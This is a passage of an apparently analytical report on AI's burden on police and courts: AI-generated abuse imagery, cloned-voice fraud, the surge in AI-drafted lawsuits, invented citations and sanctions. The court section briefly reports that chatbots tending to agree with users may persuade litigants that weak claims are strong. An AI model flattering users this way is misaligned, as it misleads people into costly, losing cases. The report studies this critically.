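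The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, counts images after an analyst has assessed them. It confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, up 14%, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). That year it also confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). One report can cover many images, but even if each AI item had been a separate report, AI would have accounted for less than 3% of all reports.

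The kind of material changed much more than the 14% rise suggests. According to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), videos went from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Still images must therefore have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. They have since rebounded, with the IWF finding 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Such swings partly reflect where analysts look. The AI count would also miss images that pass for photographs, so it could understate the problem more as the tools improve.

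AI appears to account for a small but fast-growing share of local reports. NCMEC's data for Georgia, published in *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff, 2026), show 14 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023, 105 in 2024 and 202 in 2025. If the task force's total stayed near 32,000, AI made up about 0.6% of its tips in 2025. Another 448 reports arrived in the first three months of 2026, or between 5% and 6% of a typical quarter's intake. 95.5 WSB's *AI-generated child sex abuse reports surge in Georgia* (2026) put the rise at more than 3,000%, but that figure compares a full year with a single quarter. The annual rate has grown even faster, though from such a small base that the percentage is a poor measure of workload. The jump in one quarter could also reflect a burst of reports from a single company or a change in labelling.

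AI could soon account for much of the growth in Georgia's tips, even though it explains little of the backlog that built up before 2026.

### Does the child in the picture exist?

An analyst who opens an unfamiliar image now has to consider three possibilities. The image may record the abuse of a real child. It may be a fake made from an ordinary photograph of a real child, who has been harmed in a different way, needs help, and may know the person responsible. Or it may show a child who does not exist.

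It has become harder to tell AI-generated images from photographs of real abuse. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI images by an overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer held in 2025. Garner writes that forensic examiners traditionally look for traces left by a camera, data stored in the file and inconsistencies from editing, all of which a generated image may lack. Michael Prado of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, has said that investigators commonly find AI images among photographs of real abuse, according to an NBC News report reposted by Latest News Todays.

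If police dismiss a real image as fake, nobody looks for the child and the abuse may continue. If they mistake a fake image for a real one, investigators search for a child who does not exist while other cases wait. The first error is clearly worse, so police have good reason to treat an image as real when they are unsure.

That caution can take a lot of police time. Suppose that 5% of a batch of doubtful images show a real child and that each search takes 40 hours. Police would spend 800 hours for every real child in the batch, nearly half a detective's working year. They should probably still search, but some of those hours would come from cases where they already know the child is real.

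AI also weakens a signal that police use to set priorities. The Massachusetts State Police acted within hours in August because the material seemed new, and new material may mean that someone is still abusing a child. Every generated image is also new, so a large number of them could fill the urgent queue with cases involving children who do not exist, unless the company's report makes clear that a user generated the image on its service.

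British police check images against a national database to see whether officers have already identified the child. HMICFRS found that some forces had backlogs of images to upload. As a result, a photograph that one force has already investigated can look new to another, which then has more unfamiliar images to distinguish from AI fakes.

Children themselves are reporting more suspected fakes. A British helpline for under-18s received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). In these cases police know the child exists, and their main task is to find whoever made the image.

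It is harder to say how often local detectives face the question. The Multnomah County Sheriff's Office called such incidents rare in *MCSO Investigating Potentially AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which announced one in the Portland area. They may be rare, or officers may be failing to recognise some of them.

### What more staff achieved in Oregon

Oregon is the clearest test of whether police lack capacity. At the start of 2024, its task force had five members, and tips waited an average of 58 days for review. With about 28 new tips a day, that implies a backlog of about 1,600. The legislature then funded 14 more positions, including two research analysts. The wait fell to 31 days after the first analyst started in June, and to a day or less after the second started in November.

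Adding staff hours shortened the delay, which indicates a lack of capacity. NCMEC had also introduced software to filter out less useful tips, which may explain part of the improvement. But the total number of tips kept rising despite the filter, and the wait fell as analysts were hired.

The effect on investigations is less certain. The share of assigned cases that became investigations rose from 23% in 2023 to 47% in 2024. It had already reached 42% in the first half of 2024, when few of the new employees could have been at work, and it rose to 52% in the second half. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come before most of the new staff started, although the department says it came after it added staff. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, since one purpose of the new positions was to track what local agencies did with their referrals.

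The department also reports that police rescued 19 children from ongoing abuse in the second half of the year, compared with two in the first. A single case can involve several children, so these figures are weak evidence of a ninefold improvement, but they suggest that unread tips can leave children in abuse.

Faster review also sends more work to local detectives. Oregon's task force increased its referrals by 45% in 2024. In May 2026 a Portland detective said their team investigated "probably 20%" of incoming tips because it lacked the manpower, according to Hoodline's *AI-Powered Predators Swamp Portland Cops With Child-Exploitation Tips* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a KATU report. Many of the other tips may not have needed a separate investigation. Historically, only 10% to 25% of the tips sent to Oregon's task force led to one, because some described no crime, some concerned suspects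 elsewhere, and several often concerned the same person. But if the state had already reviewed Portland's tips, 20% is very low.

### How much would better reports help?

Better reports would shorten the review of tips, but review is probably a small part of the work. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each of Oregon's 10,372 tips, 17.5% of them become investigations, and each investigation takes 40 hours, then review takes about 3,500 hours a year and investigation about 73,000. Removing half of the useless tips would save less than 2% of the total time. The durations are guesses, but even if investigations take 40 hours each, review would have to take seven hours per tip to use as much time.

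Good reports can add to the police workload, because a tip with a suspect's name and address gives a detective a search to carry out, while one that does not show where the suspect lives may not lead to an investigation. Oregon expects NCMEC's filter to raise the share of tips that lead to investigations. That would help children, but it would not reduce the police workload, and neither would a million fewer empty reports from Amazon.

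The better reason to improve reports is that they could help police choose cases more wisely. A company usually knows whether its own software generated an image, and saying so in the report could spare a detective days of searching for a child who may not exist. The report should also include any original photograph the user uploaded, because the child in that photograph is real.

British forces differ widely in how well they cope. In one force, some officers had 30 to 54 cases each. Cheshire Constabulary limits its officers to ten, and inspectors found no overdue work there in 2024. Warwickshire Police uses software from the NCA to see referrals within a day and has no backlog. Northumbria Police trains staff to check devices at the scene, so fewer go to the laboratory. The last three forces show that long queues are not inevitable, although HMICFRS chose them as examples of good practice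 and some may have had lighter demand to begin with.

Some of their advantage comes from organisation. A force that does not know how old its oldest referrals are could start by listing them, which requires no new detectives. Some American units are also trying AI tools to sort evidence. But Cheshire's limit of ten cases works because its team is well staffed, and HMICFRS found that many forces were still short of investigators even after inspectors had pointed out the shortage.

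Training is a separate problem. When HMICFRS wrote its report, England and Wales had no national course on investigating online child sexual abuse. The official guidance was 128 pages long, and officers often told inspectors that they did not feel equipped for the job. Warwickshire used a five-day course from an outside provider instead. Such a course can prevent mistakes, but it does not reduce the backlog of phones waiting to be examined at the laboratory.

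Examining devices quickly does not guarantee a good investigation. HMICFRS praised Durham's police for an agreement to examine devices within nine months, with high-risk cases sometimes completed the same day. A month later, Police Professional's *Online CSE* (2026) reported that a January inspection of the same force had found a "deeply troubling" picture in its online child exploitation cases.

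For abuse material, then, police are mainly short of people to investigate cases and examine devices. Better training and management would make them more effective, and better reports would help them find the right cases.

### Why cloned voices are a different problem

In voice-clone fraud, a fraudster uses software to imitate a particular person's voice, such as a daughter asking for bail money or a manager asking for an urgent payment. Police usually learn of it from the victim, often after the money is gone.

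The local officer then has a jurisdiction problem. The caller may be abroad, the phone number may be fake, and the receiving account may belong to a go-between who has already passed the money on. A town detective can take a statement and ask the bank for records, but cannot make a foreign bank or phone company respond. Larger agencies can seek help from other countries, but a small loss will seldom justify the effort. American victims can also complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center collects reports nationwide and can link cases that look isolated to local police, but it does not investigate every complaint.

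In a fraud case, whether the caller's voice was cloned matters much less than whether an image is real in an abuse case. Fraud is a crime even if the caller was a good mimic, and there is no unidentified child to find. Victims rarely have a recording, so police often could not determine whether the voice was cloned anyway. This makes AI's share of impersonation fraud hard to count, and it cannot be inferred from a rise in total losses.

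The most useful training is probably short. It would teach front-desk officers to tell fraud victims to call their bank's fraud department immediately, before giving a full statement, because the bank may still be able to stop the transfer. Banks and telephone companies can act within minutes, but police investigations almost never move that fast.

More detectives would therefore probably help abused children more than fraud victims. If so, even well-staffed forces should still solve only a small share of reported cloned-voice frauds, and the amount of money recovered should depend mainly on how quickly victims and banks act. Police could test this by recording suspected voice cloning separately from other impersonation and noting the time between the payment and the first call to the bank.

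## Can courts handle the rise in AI-drafted lawsuits?

Police can postpone low-priority tips, and many tips never lead to an investigation, but a properly filed lawsuit stays open until a judge disposes of it or the parties settle or drop it. US federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale when they are busy, as Shah and Levy (2026) explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They can't hire more judges either, because only Congress can create judgeships, and its last comprehensive expansion was in 1990.

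People who bring or defend a case without a lawyer, known as "pro se" litigants, need more of a court's time than people who have one. Under a 1972 Supreme Court decision, *Haines v. Kerner*, federal judges must read their papers charitably, and judges often overlook technical defects. Courts also screen their complaints for frivolous claims and explain procedures that a lawyer would already know.

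Fewer of these cases used to be filed because a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, was hard to write. A federal complaint has to show why the court has jurisdiction and state enough facts to make the claim plausible. A chatbot can now draft one in minutes at almost no cost, although filing it still costs $405.

### What the federal records show

Anand Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California studied records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards (fiscal years end in September). They left out prisoners' cases, which follow different rules. They also left out organised mass litigation, such as suits over a product recall, where a single event can produce thousands of filings.

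| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, early in fiscal 2023. Self-represented filings that year were 18% above their long-run average, but their share of all cases had not changed, because filings by lawyers had risen by about as much. The share began to rise in 2024.

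Almost all of the growth came from people who chose to sue. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year before AI to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Most of the rise comes from kinds of case in which people often went without a lawyer even before AI. Shah and Levy sorted 86 categories of case by how common self-representation was before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in categories where it was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved in those where it was rare, such as patents and product liability. A civil rights complaint is largely a written account of what happened, which a chatbot can help to write, while a patent case needs expert witnesses and a long exchange of evidence. A change in one court's rules can't explain the rise,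 because all but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in their busiest year before AI.

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure is about 13% to 24%.

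That 18% covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people. The complaints came from a public archive of documents uploaded mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers. It contains too few self-represented cases, so if people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

### More cases, and more paper in each

A court records each step in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order, as an entry on the case's docket. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to cases in 54 of the 94 federal district courts, which handle about 80% of self-represented cases. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI.

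Total entries rose by a factor of 2.58 because there were more cases and more entries in each case. Entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, a factor of 1.38, so the number of cases per court must have risen by a factor of about 1.87. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide a product between its factors, about two-thirds of the increase came from more cases and one-third from more entries per case.

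The rise in activity per case is the less certain of the two. It appeared only in 2025. Over the period since late 2022, total docket entries were up by an average of 64%. The 2025 rise also followed a gap in the docket data for late 2024. The gap mainly affected cases with lawyers, but a change in the data source could still explain part of the rise. Docket entries are a crude measure of work, since a one-line notice of a hearing counts as much as a 40-page motion.

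Docket entries rose by roughly 43% across all cases, a figure obtained by multiplying Shah and Levy's entries per case by their case counts. TechRound, a British technology site, greatly overstated the change when it reported that docket activity in affected courts was up 158%, because that figure covers only self-represented cases, which are about a sixth of the total. About two-thirds of the overall increase came from cases with lawyers, who also have AI tools. Entries in those cases rose from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. An entry in a self-represented case may still take a judge longer, because nobody with legal training has put the argument in order.

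Federal courts had not visibly slowed under this load. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. The same was broadly true of cases with lawyers, so there is no sign that judges made other civil litigants wait longer. By mid-2025, courts were closing more than 4,000 self-represented cases a quarter within 180 days of filing, up from about 2,000. But if twice as many cases arrive and each takes as long as before, about twice as many are open at any time.

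How the courts managed this is unclear. They may have had spare capacity, or staff may have worked longer hours. Judges may also have given each case less attention, as Lipsky's account of overloaded public agencies would predict. How long cases take doesn't show which of these happened. A better test would be whether appeal courts have started to reverse more dismissals of cases brought by people without lawyers.

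### A second count of the same courts

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal filings from 2008 to 2025 and found a similar rise. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. But total filings rose only 2.9%, from an average of 36,697 a quarter to 37,765, because cases with lawyers fell slightly while self-represented plaintiffs' cases rose 55%.

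Shah and Levy put the growth in total filings at 14.4%. Their figure differs from Cohen-Sasson's mainly because they compare fiscal 2025 alone with the long-run average, whereas Cohen-Sasson averages the whole period since November 2022 and counts a narrower set of cases. By either measure, the mix of cases has changed much more than the total.

Cohen-Sasson also tested whether the self-represented share jumped when ChatGPT came out and found no statistically clear jump. But the share began to grow faster, from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about three, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. This pattern fits AI as a cause, since people tend to take up new tools gradually. The faster growth also makes the reassuring figures on delay a less reliable guide to the present, because they cover cases filed up to mid-2025 and a court close to its limit can slow down abruptly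 after a small further increase.

The second part of the study examined 12,842 complaints from self-represented litigants in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, two large categories where the rise was steep. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly. After subtracting that baseline, 13.9% of later complaints written without a court template looked AI-drafted.

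The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% of the cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4% for other plaintiffs, but they won only three of 47 cases, too few to draw any conclusion from the difference.

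Part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. AI use rose steeply, so flagged complaints are on average more recent, and many recent cases are still open. The recent cases that have already ended are the quick ones, often early dismissals. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by comparing outcomes within the same 180-day window for every case. They found little change, as dismissals went from about 60% of outcomes to 63%. The two results are compatible even if the whole gap is real. If about one complaint in six is AI-drafted and those are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by little more than one point.

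Cohen-Sasson offers several reasons why a more polished complaint might do worse. Chatbots produce citations more easily than the specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and chatbots that tend to agree with users may persuade them that weak claims are strong. The study can't separate these explanations. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened access to drafting without a matching gain in access to remedies.

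### Is AI the cause?

Neither study shows that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group of courts or litigants without them to use as a comparison. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, although they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* overreaches. It notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as household debt grew and more borrowers fell behind on payments. It also notes that self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% to 14% of the federal docket, during a financial crisis and long before ChatGPT.

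The comparison with 2008 is a good one. More than a third of the district courts in Shah and Levy's data had their busiest pre-AI year for self-represented cases between 2010 and 2013, so the supposedly steady 11% hides a real response to hard times. The objection about 2021 is weaker, because the early rise only made up for the pandemic dip. In Shah and Levy's case-level data, which give somewhat higher shares than the annual tables, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022 and reached 19.9% by 2025.

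Debt also doesn't explain the federal figures well. Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would increase the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell. Courts waive filing fees for people who can't afford them, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If poverty were driving the surge, that share would probably have risen.

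A more convincing rival explanation is the federal government's retreat from enforcement in 2025. By October of that year, according to Georgetown Law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost most of its lawyers. People those agencies might have protected may have filed their own lawsuits. This could matter a good deal, because more than half of the increase over the long-run average came in fiscal 2025. But it can't explain the rise in 2024, when the previous administration was still in office.

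Georgetown Law also objects to the detector, Pangram, because it is proprietary and the one benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal text. Other research has found that AI detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 legal complaints from before ChatGPT, which partly answers the worry about false alarms. They have no similar check on how much AI text it missed. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes the 1,600 documents as self-represented filings and as the core of the paper. The rise in cases comes from court records and does not depend on the detector.

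A rough calculation from Cohen-Sasson's figures suggests that causes other than AI may have contributed to the rise. Filings by self-represented plaintiffs have exceeded their earlier average since ChatGPT's release, and the excess makes up about 35% of their filings in that period. But only about 10% of all complaints in the text sample, including those on court templates, showed signs of AI drafting beyond the baseline. Even if none of those lawsuits would have existed without AI, they would account for less than a third of the rise. AI's contribution could be much larger, though, because the measure misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

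AI is probably a major cause of the faster growth in lawsuits since 2024, because the growth is concentrated in the kinds of cases where drafting is the main obstacle. Nobody has yet shown how much of the growth is due to AI.

### State courts, where most cases are

State and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation in the United States. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because fees are lower and the rules simpler, but they haven't tested this. These courts had little spare capacity. At a Stanford conference in April 2026, panellists described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

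The best state-level evidence on AI drafting is a Stanford study of complaints from four state courts, published in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar share for San Francisco, and both counties' figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share among self-represented complaints in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints showed the same signs.

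The study supports Georgetown Law's doubts about detectors but also shows a way to address them. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their tools on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, a strong sign of AI use, and compared those filings with complaints from before ChatGPT. Santa Clara County includes much of Silicon Valley, so 72% is probably well above the national figure. The percentages also describe only how people write complaints, so they don't show whether the number of lawsuits has changed.

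State case counts are harder to interpret. Civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, which raises AI as a possible reason. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know whether AI is responsible. AI seems unlikely to explain that year's rise, because contract disputes drove it, and these include debt claims, which companies usually file through lawyers. In federal courts, where the data are better, the share of self-represented cases had not yet risen.

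Evidence from Britain is even thinner. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes public bodies struggling with AI-written complaints, but the number of complaints to councils or regulators can't be used to estimate the number of tribunal claims.

### Is this a harm at all?

Unlike a fake nude, which harms someone as soon as it exists, an AI-drafted lawsuit may be a proper use of the courts. The clearest example is in Vermont, where self-represented cases went from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the new ones came from immigrants who had applied for green cards or similar benefits, sometimes two or more years earlier, and wanted a judge to order the government to decide. One widely shared online guide advised applicants to have Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Shah and Levy call these legitimate individual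 cases. They gave the court far more work, but they arose from an agency's delay, and AI gave the people waiting an affordable way to challenge it.

Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, argues in *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025) that American courts work for disputes worth $50,000 or more, but that most disputes are smaller and free legal help will never cover them all. Bibas would loosen the rules on who may practise law, simplify procedure and use AI responsibly to give people help they can't otherwise afford. On this view, the old 11% share was low partly because people with good claims could not write a complaint.

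Case outcomes give this argument some support. Settlements in self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by mid-2025. Dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Some of the settlements presumably gave people money or a decision they would not have got before. Others may have happened only because settling cost the defendant less than paying a lawyer to respond.

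Outright victories remain below 1% of outcomes. Levy told MLex, a legal news service, that wins are "very, very, very rare" and that it is unclear whether people are getting more justice in substance (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). Cohen-Sasson replies that being heard has value even for people who lose, and that more filings at the same win rate still produce more wins. But people can also lose $405 and months of their time on a case that a chatbot wrongly called strong.

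Defendants also bear costs. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports complaints from lawyers about a wave of suits by self-represented litigants against mortgage companies, many of them repeating arguments that courts have already rejected. These lawyers have an interest in describing the suits as worthless, but a company has to answer even a hopeless one.

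Georgetown Law's sharpest criticism is that calling self-represented litigants a "burden" blames people for using the only help they can afford. It adds that corporate debt collectors use AI to file lawsuits in bulk and often win because the defendant never responds. The docket figures partly support this criticism, since cases with lawyers account for most of the extra paperwork in federal courts. Lawyers also misuse AI. In September 2026, three Florida judges criticised a family lawyer for AI-generated "frivolous, scattershot arguments", according to *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026). Still, a legitimate case can take up a judge's time, and measuring that time does not mean blaming the person who filed it.

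The rise in filings is therefore only partly harmful. It harms people when hopeless cases delay good ones, when defendants pay to answer baseless claims, or when a chatbot misleads the person filing. Federal data up to mid-2025 show no general delay, and nobody has measured the other two harms.

### How judges have responded

Maritza Braswell, a federal judge in Colorado, sees more AI-drafted papers but, like many colleagues, finds the cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). This is plausible because judges must read self-represented complaints charitably and can spend a long time working out what a confused one is asking for. A chatbot at least puts the complaint into numbered paragraphs. If many cases have become easier in this way, hours per case may have risen less than one would expect from the number of docket entries.

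Others want limits on AI filings. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes American judges as resorting to "drastic measures".

US courts have long been able to order people with a record of baseless suits to get a judge's permission before filing another. These orders are suited to the few people who file constantly, but those people don't seem to be behind this surge. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. An order based on past abuse can't stop someone's first lawsuit. A higher filing fee would reach first-time filers,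 but it would deter people with good claims as well as bad ones, and it wouldn't affect people with fee waivers.

Rules on AI use do little to limit the number of lawsuits. Shah and Levy report that most federal district courts make lawyers certify whether they used AI, which may prompt them to check their work but doesn't reduce the number of cases. State rules are patchy. In North Carolina, the Supreme Court has adopted none and only one trial court district has its own order, according to Denning, in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. Cohen-Sasson opposes banning self-represented litigants from using AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would take help away from people with good claims.

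The remaining options would help courts get through more cases. Cohen-Sasson recommends staff training, procedures for sorting new complaints, and careful trials of AI tools for courts. Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that such tools could let courts preserve wider access even as caseloads grow. Some of this has begun, including a Texas project that uses AI to categorise cases, according to Michigan News Source. Saxena reports that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, but that doesn't mean they rely on it to clear their dockets.

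Courts adopt AI tools more slowly than litigants do, partly for good reasons. A person with a grievance can start using a chatbot the same evening, while a court has to buy the system, test it and check that it treats both sides fairly. Shah and Levy write that current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, and they suggest relaxing it. Judges would then spend less time writing, but they would still have to read the papers and check the draft. If they skipped that step, they would make more mistakes, which would mostly harm people without a lawyer to spot them.

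Shah and Levy also suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, whom the district courts appoint themselves, or to a new lower court that would sort the simplest ones mostly with AI. A new court would need an act of Congress. Magistrate judges already handle much of the early work in civil cases, but both sides normally have to consent before one can decide a whole case. Courts could start by explaining the option of consenting to a magistrate judge to self-represented plaintiffs when they file.

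## Can courts detect invented citations and fabricated evidence?

More filings also mean more material for courts to check, and the time and money this takes depend on what someone has made up. A legal citation gives the volume and page where a decision appears, so anyone with a case database can find out in minutes whether the decision exists. Recordings have no such index, so testing one may require the phone that supposedly made it and a forensic expert, whom neither side may be able to afford.

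### What the count of invented citations covers

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations and usually have the databases to do it, so lack of access can't explain their 39% share.

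The list grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). That is about three new cases a day, and the rate since then has been about five a day.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a few in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. It therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly withdrew, or that a judge ignored without comment. It also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate.

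Charlotin's count could be rising because people use AI more or because judges check filings more. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection is the main reason, since better detection would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak because courts rarely go back over old filings, so a fake that a court missed in 2023 left no decision for Charlotin to find.

Invented cases are the most common type of error in the database, but Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found many false quotations and misdescribed precedents. These take longer to catch because the case exists, and someone has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

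### Have sanctions worked?

The heaviest penalties have grown since the first well-known case in 2023, but light ones remain common. Most of the examples below come from Vaquill. *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026) describes *Buchanan*, and Charlotin lists *Billups*.

| Case | Date | Consequence for the lawyers |
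|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* | November 2023 | suspension, with 90 days served |
| *Buchanan v. Vuori* | November 2025 | $250, motion struck out, referral to a conduct committee |
| *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* | December 2025 | removal from the case, a fine, an audit of all past filings |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 |
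| *Fletcher v. Experian* | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment (median $3,000) and 116 with a professional sanction. Some of the payments cover the other side's legal fees. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem sooner.

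Payments of this size give lawyers little financial reason to check citations. Suppose one AI-drafted brief in ten contains an invented case and judges catch them all. If 27% of those lawyers pay $3,000, a lawyer who never checks would pay about $80 per brief on average, less than most lawyers charge for an hour's work. Suspension and a damaged reputation should deter lawyers more, but judges don't catch every fake.

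US entries involving lawyers have kept rising despite sanctions, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. Lawyers' use of AI probably grew over the same period, so sanctions may still have reduced the share of AI-drafted briefs that contain fakes. *Billups* is discouraging, though, because the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, even though the attorneys had attended training, as Charlotin notes.

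A lawyer's mistake can also harm clients. In *Buchanan*, the court struck out a motion to approve a settlement of workers' wage claims, which delayed the settlement.

Fines are a poor remedy for people without lawyers, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that these litigants give a chatbot the muddled or incomplete accounts most likely to produce errors, and are the least able to spot those errors. Courts often respond to these litigants with a warning. Lawyers, by contrast, have the means to check, and their problem is mostly that they have too little incentive to do it.

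Florida now requires court filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This requirement adds little for lawyers, who were already responsible for what they file, but it may alert people who have never heard of invented citations. Courts could also check every citation against a case database when a document is filed. The software should look up each case directly instead of asking a chatbot, because even AI research tools made for lawyers gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study that UNC Law Library cites.

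### When the judge's office makes the mistake

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion included invented quotations, and Wingate's order named people who weren't parties to the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against the chambers' policy, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both said the rulings had gone out before their usual review.

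A ban on AI was therefore not enough to protect Neals's chambers. In both cases, the parties did the checking that the judge's staff had skipped. Someone without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice the errors, and a litigant may also hesitate to accuse the judge who is deciding the case.

Such errors could become more common as judges use AI more. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that fewer than one in four respondents used it weekly or daily. Only 112 of the 502 judges contacted replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

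### The Mendones videos

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, is the clearest known case of someone offering deepfakes to a court as evidence. In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case in their favour without a trial. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Their exhibits included two videos in which a woman named Geri Haas seemed to speak as a witness.

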